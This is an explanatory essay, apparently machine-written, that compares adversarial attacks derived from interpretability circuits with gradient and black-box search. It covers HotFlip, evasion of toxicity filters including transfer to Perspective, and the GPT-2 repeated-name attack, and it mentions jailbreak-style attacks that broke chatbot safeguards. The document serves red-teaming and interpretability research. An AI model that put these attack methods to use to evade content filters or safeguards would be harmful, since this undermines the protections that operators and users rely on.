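# Interpretability-Derived Attacks Compared with Black-Box Search

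## What is being compared, and what "harder" means

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model fail at a task it normally does well. Researchers first described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and later found them for speech recognition, game-playing agents and language models. Attackers use them to get past filters and safeguards. Developers also search for them, a practice called red-teaming, to find a model's failures before anyone else does.

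Researchers can find adversarial examples by trying inputs and observing the outputs, or by working out how the model computes its answer and designing an input that should break that computation. Working out the computation is called mechanistic interpretability, and it is slow, skilled work. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced part of the mechanism of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used it to design adversarial examples. They conceded that a search without the mechanism could have found these examples, though one would expect the extra work to yield attacks that such a search would miss. Whether such a search could usually find interpretability-derived attacks depends on what they are compared with and what "harder" means.

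*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), for example, describes an attack on a classifier that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One item, on the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, mentioned a mood of optimism, and the classifier filed it under World with 57% confidence. Changing a single letter, so that "mood" read "mooP", made the classifier file it under Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. In a test with crowd workers, such changes lowered median accuracy only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

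### Four levels of knowledge

In black-box search, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. They submit the sentence, read the label and perhaps the confidence, change something and submit again. Done naively, this takes many queries. The Soweto sentence has about a hundred characters, so with an alphabet of a hundred symbols there are about ten thousand single-letter swaps to try, before counting changes to two letters at once. In practice, attackers search more selectively. A common word-level method is to delete each word in turn, note how far the model's confidence drops, and then replace words in order of importance. More recent methods train the attacker. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach an attacking program which changes work on a given target, and reduces the target's accuracy on a sentence-inference task to 2% within 20 queries.

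Gradients are the next step up, and they require the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A neural network is one long piece of arithmetic, so calculus gives the rate at which its error would change if any number in the input moved slightly. Those rates are the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character as a row of zeros with a single one, whose place marks the letter. Write $J$ for the model's error and $x_i^{(a)}$ for the entry that stands for letter $a$ at position $i$. Swapping $a$ for $b$ at that position then changes the error by roughly

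$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every letter at every position, and the attacker picks the swap with the largest estimate. An attacker without gradients has to run the model once per swap. The estimate holds only for small changes, and replacing a letter is not a small one, so a careful attacker still tests the best few candidates by running the model on them.

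Notice how little this procedure explains. It delivers a letter to change, and no account of why a capital P should suggest technology.

An attacker with the weights can also look at the model's internal representations, called activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The difference between the average activations for many World items and for many Sci/Tech items is a direction that roughly separates the two categories inside the model. A representation-level attack looks for edits that push a sentence along such a direction. After finding their attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked which words the classifier represents most similarly to a misspelt one. They found that the closest words to "taln", a corruption of "talk", were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". This suggests why changing one letter has such a large effect, but it doesn't explain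 how the classifier gets from "tale" to a category.

A circuit is meant to supply that missing account. It is a small set of the model's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, many of the components of interest are attention heads, which move information between words. For each word, a head computes a set of weights over other words in the text and copies in information from those with the most weight. To learn what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they set its output to zero or to an average over many inputs and observe how the model's behaviour changes. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that zeroing the heads identified as those through which adversarial text misleads toxicity classifiers improved accuracy under attack without reducing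 accuracy on ordinary text.

A standard test for a proposed circuit is whether it is faithful. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines a circuit as faithful if the model still performs the task when every connection outside the circuit is corrupted. Passing this test shows which parts of the model perform the task, but not what each part does. To find that out, researchers guess each component's function, design an experiment to check the guess, and repeat until they are satisfied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the least formulaic part of the job. Software now automates much of the search for the relevant components, but not this cycle of guessing and testing.

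A circuit-derived attack starts from a completed explanation of how the model works. Suppose an analyst found heads that respond to a capital letter inside a word, as in many product names, and a later component that adds up those responses as evidence for Sci/Tech. Nobody has published such a circuit for a news classifier, but it would let the analyst predict that "marKs" or "birthDay" would work as well as "mooP", and that plain "moop" would do nothing. An analyst would never get this kind of prediction from a gradient. The prediction might well be wrong, since in another of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, the inner capital in "oBposition" caused an item on British politics to be classified as Business.

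### Having the weights is not understanding them

The usual terms in computer security obscure most of these distinctions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box according to how much the attacker knows about the training data, architecture and parameters. Attacks that use gradients, representations or circuits all count as white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists both gradient-based attacks and mechanistic interpretability among the things that full access makes possible. That grouping is reasonable when the topic is access, but developers have full access to their own models and in almost all cases, as Sharkey and colleagues note, do not understand the mechanisms inside them.

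When a white-box attack beats a black-box one, gradients alone may explain the difference. Researchers who claim that circuit analysis helps therefore have to show that it improves on gradients, which the same access provides with little extra effort.

Not every internal signal helps, either. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) counted how many characters an attacker had to change before a toxicity classifier stopped flagging a comment. Random changes took 56.0 on average, while gradient-guided changes took between 3.2 and 13.8, depending on how thorough the search was. Choosing positions by the classifier's own attention weights, which show how much each character contributes to the summary used for the verdict, took 70.6 changes, more than choosing at random.

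### Several questions in one word

"Harder to produce" partly means requiring more resources, but different kinds of resources are difficult to compare. One is access to the model's weights, without which an attacker cannot compute its gradients. Attackers can sometimes get around this by transfer, which means developing an attack on one model and using it on another. Gil and colleagues ran gradient attacks on their own toxicity classifier, trained a second network to imitate those attacks, and used it against Google's Perspective, a commercial toxicity filter they could only query. Perspective's verdict changed to uncertain or non-toxic for 42% of 136 toxic comments.

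Compute is easier to measure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes to put all attacks on one scale by counting arithmetic operations, including those of any auxiliary model that proposes prompts and any judge that scores the answers. On this scale, a gradient step takes only about as much computation as two queries, because running the model backwards to its input takes about as many operations as running it forwards. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, reports queries, elapsed time and operations separately, because an attack can be efficient by one measure and wasteful by another. Neither paper counts the hours people spend interpreting the model, which may be the largest part of the effort in a circuit-derived attack. That work could also reduce the computation needed. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided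 Surrogates* (2026) builds on the finding that many behaviours depend on small parts of a model, and reduces the computation for adversarial optimisation by concentrating on those parts.

Another question is which method succeeds more often with the same resources. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which an attack gets the behaviour it seeks. This rate means little unless the resources used are also reported. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tests random suffixes, a gradient attack and a black-box search on models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. It finds that success rose smoothly with the computation used, so an attack that looks weak may only have stopped early.

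The range of permitted changes matters as much. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that people who propose a new search method often loosen the rules on what counts as a valid change at the same time, so that nobody can tell which of the two raised the success rate. They held the rules fixed and compared methods for swapping words in reviews and other short texts. These are some of their results for BERT, a language model from Google, which they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews:

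| How the attacker picks words to replace | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| In random order | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranked by gradient | 77.6% | 189 |
| Ranked by deleting each word in turn | 91.9% | 364 |
| Trying every word at each step | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Particle swarm (a population of candidates) | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Here ranking by gradient did worse than an outputs-only method that needed about twice the queries. Across 15 such comparisons, ranking by outputs did as well as ranking by gradient, or better, in 12. At very small query budgets, ranking by gradient did better, because the outputs-only method deletes every word in turn and uses up queries before the attack begins. These attacks use gradients only to rank the words, while HotFlip also uses them to choose the replacement. But HotFlip's large margin was over a method that tried random character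 changes. Conclusions about the value of gradients depend heavily on how good the competing black-box method was, and by 2026 those methods had improved a lot. Against generative models, Chen and colleagues report beating a strong optimisation-based method in four settings out of six.

The two methods could have equal success rates and still find different failures. Each might fool the classifier on 80 items in 100, one with typos and the other with a peculiarity that no typo search would reach. Casper and colleagues argue that this happens with language models, where gradient methods produce gibberish strings that work as attacks but that a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find. A circuit-derived attack raises the question of whether a search that takes less work would have found it, which is hard to answer after the fact. Once somebody knows that capitals inside words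 fool the classifier, they can easily set up a search over capitalisation that finds the flaw in minutes, but they have used that knowledge to choose what to search. A fair test therefore has to fix the search space before anyone knows the flaw.

Finally, one failing input, such as "MooP", differs from a rule for generating many, such as "any capital inside a word". One can test a rule by its failure rate, the share of inputs of that kind on which the model fails. A rule is far more useful to a developer, who could repair the whole class. Circuits seem the natural source of rules, but Gil and colleagues' imitation network also generates attacks for any comment it receives, and it contains no explanation that a person could read. It is 19 to 39 times faster than gradient searches that need about as many character changes. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits can approximate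 a model well on average over a task but badly on individual inputs, and an attack has to work on individual inputs.

### The comparison that would answer the question

A good comparison would give three teams the same model, task, permitted changes and total budget. The first team would see only outputs, the second would also get gradients, and the third would get both and work out a circuit. The third team's interpretation work, including researchers' time, would count against its budget. Comparing the first two teams would measure the value of having the weights, and comparing the second and third would measure the value of understanding them. A control that picks changes at random would also help, since Gil and colleagues needed one to see that their attention signal did worse than random choice.

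Charging for the interpretation changes what counts as winning. Let $I$ be its cost, $c_g$ the cost of finding one failure with gradients, and $c_k$ the cost of finding one with the circuit in hand. After $n$ failures the circuit has paid for itself if $I + n c_k < n c_g$, which is to say if

$$n > \frac{I}{c_g - c_k}.$$

Suppose interpretation takes as much effort as a million queries and reduces the queries needed per failure from 60 to 10. It then breaks even at 20,000 failures, so it isn't worthwhile for someone who wants only a handful of adversarial examples. If the other teams would never find the failure at all, $c_g$ has no finite value, and a single discovery can justify the effort. If the same circuit also serves other purposes, only part of $I$ has to be attributed to the attack.

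Experiments of this kind are rare. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that much interpretability work lacks rigorous comparison with alternatives. It also notes that in existing comparisons on a related task, steering a language model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning often do better than interpretability methods. The question was still open in November 2026, when a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, asked when mechanistic analysis is necessary and when something simpler suffices.

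### What each side expects

Sharkey and colleagues hope that insight into a model's mechanism could help red-teaming by giving developers a head start in finding failures, since developers hold the weights and users mostly do not. In their representation-level example, researchers found a direction in chat models' activations that governs refusal of harmful requests, and others then searched for prompts that keep the activations away from it. Sharkey and colleagues say this may be more efficient than optimising over the whole model, but they acknowledge that many red-teaming methods already use gradients, so insight would add to what gradients already provide. They also acknowledge that circuit researchers have so far chosen tasks that are easy to study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

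Casper and colleagues give several arguments for granting auditors white-box access, and not all of them are arguments for studying circuits. Their argument about attacks is mainly about gradients, and they concede that some black-box methods are competitive on language models and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They defend interpretability separately, arguing that queries can show that a failure exists but no finite number of them can show that none does, whereas knowledge of the internals can at least supply evidence of absence. That is a good reason to want interpretability in an audit, and later audits of models with planted flaws tested its usefulness there, but it has little to do with whether interpretability produces better attacks.

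The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. It complains that the field judges its results by its own standards, and points to an attack from that year that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots without interpreting anything. The essay suggests that the safety community would have been very excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same by studying internals. This is a strong example, but the attack used gradients from openly available models. It therefore shows that an attack can succeed without an understanding of the model's internals, but doesn't show how much access to weights helps. The essay also grants that interpretability tools can be useful in red-teaming and might help find problems that test sets and adversaries alone would miss.

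Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), object to circuits in particular. They favour methods that work with representations, and think that the bottom-up study of components has returned roughly nothing for the money. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in which researchers worked intensively for months to identify a group of components for one task, but the explanation fit less well when the task's format changed slightly. Their deeper argument is that a model takes up terabytes, so an explanation compressed enough for a person to understand must leave out the edge cases, where the danger tends to be.

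Gaps in a circuit explanation probably matter less for attacks than they seem to, even though adversarial examples are edge cases. Certifying that a model is safe requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important, whereas a partial one may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one exploitable fact about the mechanism and can check it in seconds by running the model. The Chinchilla result is more worrying for attackers, because months of work on a rule that weakens when the task format changes will yield fewer failures than its discoverers expected.

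## The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 and the attack it suggested

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", it nearly always ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names in the prompt, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

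The researchers built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. To score an answer, they compared logits, the raw scores a language model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is $d$ higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" has $e^d$ times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The wrong name scored higher on 0.7% of prompts.

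### How the model finds the right name

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that act directly on the prediction, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. To test a head, they ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced the head's output in the normal run with its output from the altered run, along one path through the network at a time. If the right name's lead shrank, that path carried information needed for the task.

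At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this position and write a signal that makes the later name-mover heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads copy the names they attend to into the prediction, so they mostly copy "Mary".

Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately. On average, the name movers gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads with one from the three-name prompts, the name movers shifted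 attention back towards the first "John".

These three families account for only 10 of the circuit's 26 heads. Another six also detect the repetition, but they use the word that followed the first "John". Two heads make the names they attend to less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The remaining eight are backups. The researchers discovered them when they ablated all three name movers at once and the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

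To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers kept the 26 heads, each only at the position in the sentence where it acts, and replaced every other head's output with its average over three-name prompts. They left the layers between the attention layers running. This reduced model kept 87% of the full model's lead for the correct name, but a search for the worst combinations of heads to remove exposed large gaps in the explanation.

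### Repeating the other name

A procedure that eliminates repeated names has no name left to predict if "Mary" also occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence about the indirect object. One of their prompts begins "John and Mary went to the store", continues "Mary had a good day" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". They used five such sentences, all unrelated to the rest of the story, and a human reader would still know that Mary gets the milk.

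An extra sentence might confuse a small model whatever it mentions, so they also ran a control in which the added sentence is about John. The first version of their paper reports these results:

| Prompts | Average lead of the right name | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject (John) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
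| Extra sentence about the indirect object (Mary) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the indirect object made failures about 33 times as common, while the control made them slightly less common. So neither the extra length nor the change of subject caused the increase.

The researchers conceded that examples this simple "could have been found without our circuit with enough effort". They also acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the examples work. In the attacked prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", a case the researchers had not analyzed because normal prompts contain only one "Mary". One of them found these examples after thinking about adversarial examples for an hour, not counting the work that five researchers had put into the circuit.

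### What a blind search would have cost

Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the circuit adds one of these sentences to each prompt and tosses a coin to decide which person it mentions. The failure rate would be 23.4% when the sentence mentions one person and 0.4% when it mentions the other, for an average of 11.9%. The tester would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first ten prompts.

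A single failure doesn't reveal a pattern, because the model occasionally fails on normal prompts too. To find the pattern, the tester could list different kinds of edit, try each on 20 prompts with fresh names, and flag any kind that produces two or more failures. If an edit makes the model fail with probability $p$, the chance of flagging it is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}-20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}.$$

For the sentence about Mary, $p$ is 0.234 and the chance of detection is 97%. For an edit with no effect, $p$ stays at 0.007 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.9%. Testing 100 kinds of edit would take 2,000 prompts and produce about one false alarm, which another 20 prompts would almost certainly rule out. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts of this type on a laptop in about ten minutes, even while recording the model's activations. At that speed, the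 whole search would take a little over an hour.

This method would often miss weaker patterns. An edit that raised the failure rate to only 5% would trigger the flag about a quarter of the time, so a tester looking for subtle effects would need many more prompts per edit. But repeating Mary's name has a large effect, so 20 prompts are more than enough to detect it.

The calculation assumes that the list of edits includes repeating a name. Wang and colleagues got that idea from the circuit, but a tester without the circuit would have to think of it unaided. Trying more prompts per edit won't reveal a flaw if the edit that exposes it isn't on the list, and 100 kinds of edit are a tiny fraction of the possible edits to a sentence. If studying the circuit narrowed many thousands of candidates to this edit, it saved far more than an hour on a laptop.

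An uninformed tester seems quite likely to have included the edit, though this is a matter of judgement. The most obvious feature of these prompts is that one name occurs twice and the other once. Anyone who wonders how a program might solve the task without understanding what giving is will soon suspect that it picks the name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues had that procedure in mind when they chose the task, so the idea came before any analysis of the model's internals. Their circuit is evidence that the model does something like this, but a tester could get much of the same evidence by repeating the name that occurs once and checking the output.

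A tester could also have found the edit by following a mechanical rule, adding a sentence that repeats one word of the original and trying each word in turn. The sentence about Mary, John and the store contains eleven different words, so testing all eleven edits would take 220 prompts. But that rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and a tester might equally have spent the time on spelling mistakes and changes of tense.

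### What testers found without the idea

The 2024 post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* later tested GPT-2 small on the same task, using every combination of names, places and objects that fits the original templates in one of their two name orders, about 9 million prompts. The model scored the wrong name above the right one on 1.348% of them, or roughly 125,000 prompts. Many of these failures had Lisa as the subject. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the right name's average lead was only 0.02, so the two names were nearly tied on average.

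The description of duplicate-token heads and name movers gives no reason to suspect Lisa. Wang and colleagues had mostly studied averages over many prompts, which hide a weakness of this kind. The exhaustive search could never have found the repeated-name attack, because all 9 million of its prompts came from the original templates, where the indirect object occurs only once before the blank. The two approaches found different failures mainly because people thought to try different prompts.

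The Lisa problem may also be specific to the smallest model. On the same prompts, GPT-2 Medium gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 0.044% of the time, and GPT-2 Large did so 0.064% of the time. These failures showed no obvious pattern by name or object.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a cruder weakness with far fewer prompts. In their set of 300, the model failed 93.3% of the time when the object being handed over was "the keys", and 7.5% of the time with the other seven objects. Over five sets of randomly generated prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%. They counted any next word other than the right name as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only cases where the other name scored higher, so these rates are not comparable with the 0.7%. Counting failures by object can reveal the pattern without access to the model's internals.

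They did look at the model's internals, but their first explanation was wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 24,576 features, the one that best separated failed prompts from successful ones had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. This suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys, and that this disrupted its choice of name. If so, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the keys prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four sets of prompts, a different feature best separated failures from successes.

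An attacker could use this failure whatever its cause, but the explanation would have been a poor guide to further attacks. Somebody who believed it might have tried other objects with a second meaning in cryptography, and the failed ablation removes the main reason to expect that to work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the cause may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features, and that removing one feature at one layer would not reveal either.

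### The model copes better than the procedure predicts

The attack did damage, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicted, but less than the explanation implied. Taken literally, the procedure of striking out repeated names would give the model no basis for choosing when both names occur twice. The two names should then score about equally, and the wrong one should win about half the time. In the experiment, however, the right name kept an average lead of 1.23 and won on more than three prompts in four.

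In 2024 another group of researchers tested the circuit on prompts that break the procedure's assumptions. With both names repeated, the full model still gave the right name an average lead of 2.118. The group also reports a figure of 89%, which seems to imply that the attack succeeds on only 11% of prompts, half as often as Wang and colleagues found. But 89% is also what one gets by converting the average lead into a probability:

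$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.118}} \approx 0.89.$$

The 89% cannot be compared directly with the 23.4%, because a probability calculated from an average lead can differ from the share of prompts counted. For Wang and colleagues' normal prompts, the same calculation would give a failure rate of 2.8%, but they counted 0.7%.

More surprisingly, the 26 heads in the extracted circuit did better alone than the full model did, on prompts that should have made the circuit fail. When the group ran the circuit with the other heads ablated, it gave the right name a lead of 2.722.

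This happens because of how researchers extract the circuit. They keep the heads that detect repetition active at the second "John", where those heads work on normal prompts, and ablate them everywhere else. At the second "Mary", these heads therefore produce only an average output, which doesn't indicate that the name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about John alone, so they suppress "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" as usual. The group called this "S2 hacking", after the standard label for the subject's second occurrence. It is an artefact of ablation, which happens to disable the part of the model that the attack exploits. In the full model, the repetition-detecting heads run at every position, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

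A researcher who used the 26 extracted heads as a stand-in for the model and searched for prompts that break them would probably have missed the repeated-name attack. The circuit's lead on normal prompts is about 3.1, and a fall to about 2.7 would hardly have stood out. Wang and colleagues found the attack because they reasoned about what the heads do and then tried their prompts on the whole model.

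The same problem affects errors that nobody has tried to provoke. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the published circuit with the model prompt by prompt. Under the kind of ablation that Wang and colleagues used, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The model made 884 errors on their pool of 100,000 test prompts. Running the circuit alone would have found about 134 of these, along with about 500 prompts that only the circuit gets wrong. The circuits they extracted with automated methods reproduced at most 41.7% of the errors under the same ablation, even though some of those methods are designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

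Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the published circuit and found an extension that reproduced 75.1% of GPT-2's errors on a fresh set of prompts, up from 14.2% for the published circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Randomly chosen extensions of similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

They then traced how the added heads produce wrong answers, using the 137 errors the extension newly recovered. Part of the explanation is that the object being given affects how the S-inhibition heads treat the subject. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object (for example, "bone") with the corresponding information for "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. This would suggest attacks that vary the object, and it might be related to the trouble with keys,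 although the two studies count failures differently.

Such an attack would rely a good deal on ordinary testing. Zhang and colleagues needed examples of the model's errors to choose which heads to add, and they found 463 by running it on 42,584 prompts. The circuit analysis then explained some of these errors. The explanation could still be worth the effort if it helped find failures outside the original templates, where a count of past errors is no guide. Theoretical work on search addresses the more general question of whether an explanation usually saves as much effort as it takes to produce.

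### An attack as a test of an explanation

Wang and colleagues attacked the model to check their explanation of it, not to outdo a search. They took the idea from *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on interpretability. Räuker and colleagues argue that interpretability methods produce hypotheses, which researchers too often present as conclusions. Looking at a component and deciding that it seems to detect something is the weakest form of evidence. It is better to make a simple prediction and confirm it, and better still to use the interpretation for something an engineer would value, such as designing a new adversarial example or making a planned change to the model's behaviour.

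The circuit's prediction that repeating the name would cause failures can be checked regardless of whether a tester could have found the repeated name without the circuit. Räuker and colleagues also warn that tests validate an interpretation only for the kind of data used in them. The attack tested the explanation on prompts beyond those Wang and colleagues had used to develop it, and the main idea held up there, though the details did not. But a successful prediction doesn't show that the circuit reduced the searching needed to find the attack, and the blind-search estimate suggests that any reduction was small unless the idea of repeating a name was hard to think of.

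The attack is also a fairly weak test, because we would expect much the same results if the model favoured whichever name had occurred less often. The right name should then have its largest lead when "John" occurs three times and "Mary" once, a slightly smaller lead when "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and no advantage when each occurs twice. The leads of 3.64, 3.55 and 1.23 follow that order. The table cannot show whether the model detects duplicates or counts names, but the experiments on individual heads can.

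The circuit includes more specific findings, which could support a harder test. The signal from the S-inhibition heads contains both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking these heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserting them into a run on the original prompt. They found that the right name's lead was approximately

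$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is intact and $-1$ if it points to the other name, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the name's identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. Reversing the position information alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, with a measured lead of $-0.99$.

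Those experiments changed the model's activations, which an attacker who can only submit text cannot do. If somebody used this result to write a prompt that misdirects the position signal without changing how often each name occurs, it would be much better evidence that knowledge of a circuit can lead to attacks that a search requiring less effort would miss. Few testers would think of such a prompt from reading the task, and a rule based on counting names would not predict its success. Repeating "Mary", by contrast, requires only noticing that "John" already occurs twice.

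## Other failures traced to circuits in small models

Wang and colleagues started with an explanation and used it to choose an input. Researchers seldom work in that order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that they usually test a proposed mechanism by changing the model's activations, and rarely by predicting its output on new inputs. As a result, there are few cases to compare with the repeated-name attack. In one of them, also in GPT-2 small, researchers found the failures by search and analyzed the circuit afterwards.

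### Wrong letters in acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 completes acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should predict "O". They built similar prompts from nouns that GPT-2 reads as single tokens, the units into which it splits text. They located the circuit with much the same replacement test as Wang and colleagues, changing the third word in the altered prompts. The heads that mattered most were 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. These heads seem to attend to the third word and copy its initial.

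The researchers used a gradient search rather than deriving an attack from this. They note that inspecting a circuit for weaknesses by hand takes time and a lot of experience. The search treats the third word as a series of numbers, shifts those numbers in the direction that most favours a wrong letter, and switches to the closest noun from a set list. They repeated this until they had 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Among these, third words beginning with A were about six times as common as in the original prompts, and those beginning with S were about three times as common.

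They returned to the circuit only after the search had found the failures, and it helped them locate the source. For the failing prompts with A, they calculated how much each head's output added to or subtracted from the correct letter's lead. All three heads reduced the lead, head 10.10 by far the most, and head 10.10's output favoured Q. The prompts with S gave the same result.

Even the location is a little uncertain, because this calculation covers only a head's direct effect on the output. Another group found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase earlier heads' output, which can make such attributions misleading. This is less likely for head 10.10, because only one layer follows it. Still, ablating the head on the failing prompts and counting how many the model then gets right would be a more convincing test.

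García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer gradients to brute force because the computation needed to try replacements "grows exponentially" with the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. With $V$ candidate words and $n$ positions, there are $V^n$ combinations, which is exponential in $n$. But they changed only the third word, so $n$ was 1. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there must be fewer single-token nouns than that. Trying every noun after 100 pairs of opening words would therefore take fewer than five million short prompts, which is manageable for such a small model.

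Testing the whole list of words would also have given a clearer result, because it would have shown the failure rate for each letter. A gradient search doesn't visit all words equally often, so the excess of A words reflects both how often the model fails on them and how often the search lands on them.

### Errors that follow from the weights

In 2021 a group of researchers found likely errors by reading a model's weights, without first looking for wrong answers. They studied transformers with a single layer of attention heads and little else. At the current word $b$, a head in such a model looks back at an earlier word $a$ with some strength, and then raises or lowers the score of each possible next word $c$. Its effect on $c$ is roughly a product,

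$$f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

The researchers called these three-word patterns skip-trigrams, since other words can come between $a$ and $b$. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Neither factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together, so the head also raises the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The researchers called these combinations bugs and found them very common.

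Here the mechanism clearly came first. It also provides a way to generate candidates by swapping the endings of two phrases that start with the same word. Few testers would think of that from watching the model's outputs, so more of the idea came from the circuit here than with the repeated name.

However, the researchers reported raised scores, and a raised score doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's performance, and other heads may compensate for them. A head also has a fixed amount of attention to divide among earlier words, so one word can crowd out another. A later critique used this to construct a task that a one-layer model with two heads can solve even though no single earlier word gives any clue to the answer. The weights therefore don't simply translate into a list of skip-trigrams, and an attacker would have to test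 each suspected bug in a sentence.

Exhaustive testing is just about possible for a model this simple. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion pairs of earlier and current words, and one run on each pair returns scores for every possible next word. Limiting the search to the 5,000 most common words would reduce this to 25 million runs. Deciding which high-scoring continuations are mistakes is harder. The researchers used their own judgement, and a tester with only the outputs would have to do the same, but with far more to read and no rule about where to look.

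### A classifier for balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. Another group of researchers studied a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to their explanation, an early head computes the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. One later head checks that the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening one. Another later head checks that no ending of the string contains more opening than closing brackets.

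The use of proportions suggests a weakness. If an ending of $n$ brackets has one opening bracket too many, the proportion is

$$\frac12+\frac1{2n}.$$

If an ending has one more opening bracket than closing brackets, opening brackets make up 67% of it when it is three brackets long, but only 51.4% when it is 37 long. An attacker who trusted the explanation would therefore try long strings whose only fault is near the beginning, such as "())(" followed by 36 balanced brackets. This string has equal numbers of both brackets and starts correctly, so only the small excess of opening brackets in one long ending shows that it is unbalanced. The classifier might still get it right, particularly since its training data included adversarial strings, but an attacker could quickly check. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a set of course notes from arena-in-12-weeks, lists adversarial examples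 for this classifier as an optional exercise after students have traced part of its circuit.

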